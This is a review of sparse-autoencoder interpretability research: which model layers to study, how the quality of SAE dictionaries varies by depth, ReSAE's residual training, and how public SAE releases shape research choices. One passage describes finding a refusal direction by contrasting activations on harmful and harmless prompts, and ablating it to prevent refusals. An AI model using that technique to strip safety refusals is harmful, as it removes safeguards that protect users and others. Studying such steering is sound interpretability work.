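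A researcher studying later layers of the Qwen3-8B chat model could try the *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries. Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing activations in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with reconstructions from base-model SAEs raised its loss only slightly more than using SAEs trained on the chat version. But the base-model SAEs reconstructed the activations noticeably less accurately, perhaps because they lacked some chat-specific features. A study of such features would therefore have more reason to use SAEs trained on the chat model.

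### Whether middle layers are best

He and colleagues tested steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a feature's direction to its activations. They looked for a feature that makes the model refuse requests. To choose the layer, they subtracted the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones at each layer. They then picked the layer where removing the resulting direction best prevented refusals without greatly changing the model's output on harmless prompts. This gave layer 18 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B and layer 19 of 36 in Qwen3-4B (counting from zero), both somewhat past the middle.

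In one test, steering Qwen3-4B at this layer raised its refusal rate on unsafe prompts from 68.5% to 95.0%. It also raised the rate on safe prompts from 3.2% to 51.6%, so the feature was effective but not very selective. He and colleagues report steering results at only one layer per model, so the experiment doesn't show that middle layers are best for steering with SAEs. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers in advance, to avoid directions that only suppress the words of a refusal.

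In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to detect prompts unlike the model's training data, such as text with typos. Their score rises when a prompt activates more features than usual or when the SAE reconstructs the prompt's activations poorly. Citing earlier SAE research, they recommend middle-to-late layers in general, but they report consistent detection results across the layers they used, which suggests that the choice of layer matters little for this task. It could matter more for detecting a particular concept, which may not form until a certain layer.

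Researchers can also choose a layer separately for each task. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, trained SAEs at the layer where simple probes could best read the relevant information. Suresh and colleagues also advise testing candidate layers on held-out data. Testing is safer than assuming that the middle layer is best, although probes alone can't show where an intervention would work.

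The same training budget may also produce a better dictionary at some depths than at others. He et al. replaced Qwen3-1.7B's activations with SAE reconstructions and measured how much the loss rose. For the residual-stream and MLP SAEs, it rose little in layers 0 and 1, much more in layers 2 to 4, and gradually less in later layers. A weak feature in layer 3 could therefore reflect a poor dictionary rather than a concept that the model barely uses.

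The damage SAEs do to the model's predictions also varies by site. He and colleagues found that attention SAEs did the most damage, whereas both Gemma Scope teams found that residual-stream SAEs did. The Gemma teams recorded attention outputs before $W_O$ and He and colleagues recorded them after it, which may explain part of the difference. Lieberum and colleagues point out that the residual stream carries information from all earlier layers, so an error there can do more harm than the same relative error in one layer's output.

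### Spacing between layers

Neighbouring layers have similar residual streams, so separate SAEs at nearby layers may spend much of their capacity learning the same features. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by predicting each selected layer's activations linearly from those of the previous selected layer and training the SAE only on what the prediction missed. If an activation at layer 10 is (5, 2) and the prediction from layer 6 is (4, 2), the SAE at layer 10 only has to represent the difference, (1, 0).

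The experiments tested three layer spacings in Gemma 2 9B, all between layers 2 and 26. The linear prediction became less accurate as the gap between layers grew, so distant layers shared less information. When SAE reconstructions replaced the activations at all the selected layers in a single run, ordinary SAEs raised the loss by 1.59 to 2.37 across the three spacings, while the new method raised it by 0.74 to 1.09.

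This shows that reducing duplication can help when several SAEs work together, but it doesn't identify the best spacing, because the number of SAEs changes with the spacing. Over this range, a gap of four layers uses seven SAEs, while a gap of eight uses four. Poduval and colleagues say that their results don't show how to choose the best set of layers for a task. They also don't test gaps as wide as the 9 to 15 layers between Gemma Scope 2's four chosen layers in the 27B model.

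### The influence of released dictionaries

A public release probably influences which parts of a model other researchers study, because using an existing dictionary is much easier than training one. None of these studies measures that influence. It is an inference from the resources needed to train dictionaries and the advice that comes with the releases.

*Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post by the DeepMind team, recommends residual-stream SAEs at the four chosen layers for finding and steering features related to a behaviour. It suggests a width of 262K and 30 to 60 active features per token. The SAEs for the other layers come only in versions sparser or denser than this, so following the advice means using one of the four. For circuits, the post recommends the transcoders that cover every layer, possibly at the smaller width to save computation. The team also planned to use the new suite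 in ARENA's introductory course materials on interpretability.

Which SAEs are available can limit which layers a study analyses. Suresh and colleagues trained their own SAEs at all eight layers of a small GPT-2 model, but for Llama 3.1 8B they used one that Goodfire had released for layer 19. Llama Scope, a public suite, covers every layer of that model, but its SAEs limit the number of active features. Suresh and colleagues' method counts active features, so they needed SAEs without a fixed limit.

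Researchers who need only one layer can train their own dictionary with fairly modest resources. For *SAEPO* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, researchers trained SAEs at layer 21 of Qwen3-1.7B and layer 27 of Qwen3-4B, about three-quarters of the way through each model. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a Qwen3-8B SAE trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.984 for preserving the model's predictions, compared with 0.989 for one trained on 500 million. At four bytes per number, activations for 5 million tokens at one site of this model would take about 82 gigabytes. The paper's title includes the caveat that SAEs that perform similarly don't necessarily learn the same features.

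Releases therefore probably have the most influence on circuit studies, which need dictionaries at many layers, and on studies of large models. This influence could make covered sites look more important than they are. If researchers publish many features from the middle of Gemma 3 and few from its MLP neurons, that may only reflect which dictionaries they could download. Comparing the layers that researchers choose in Gemma 3 with those they choose in similar models that have no public suite would test this.
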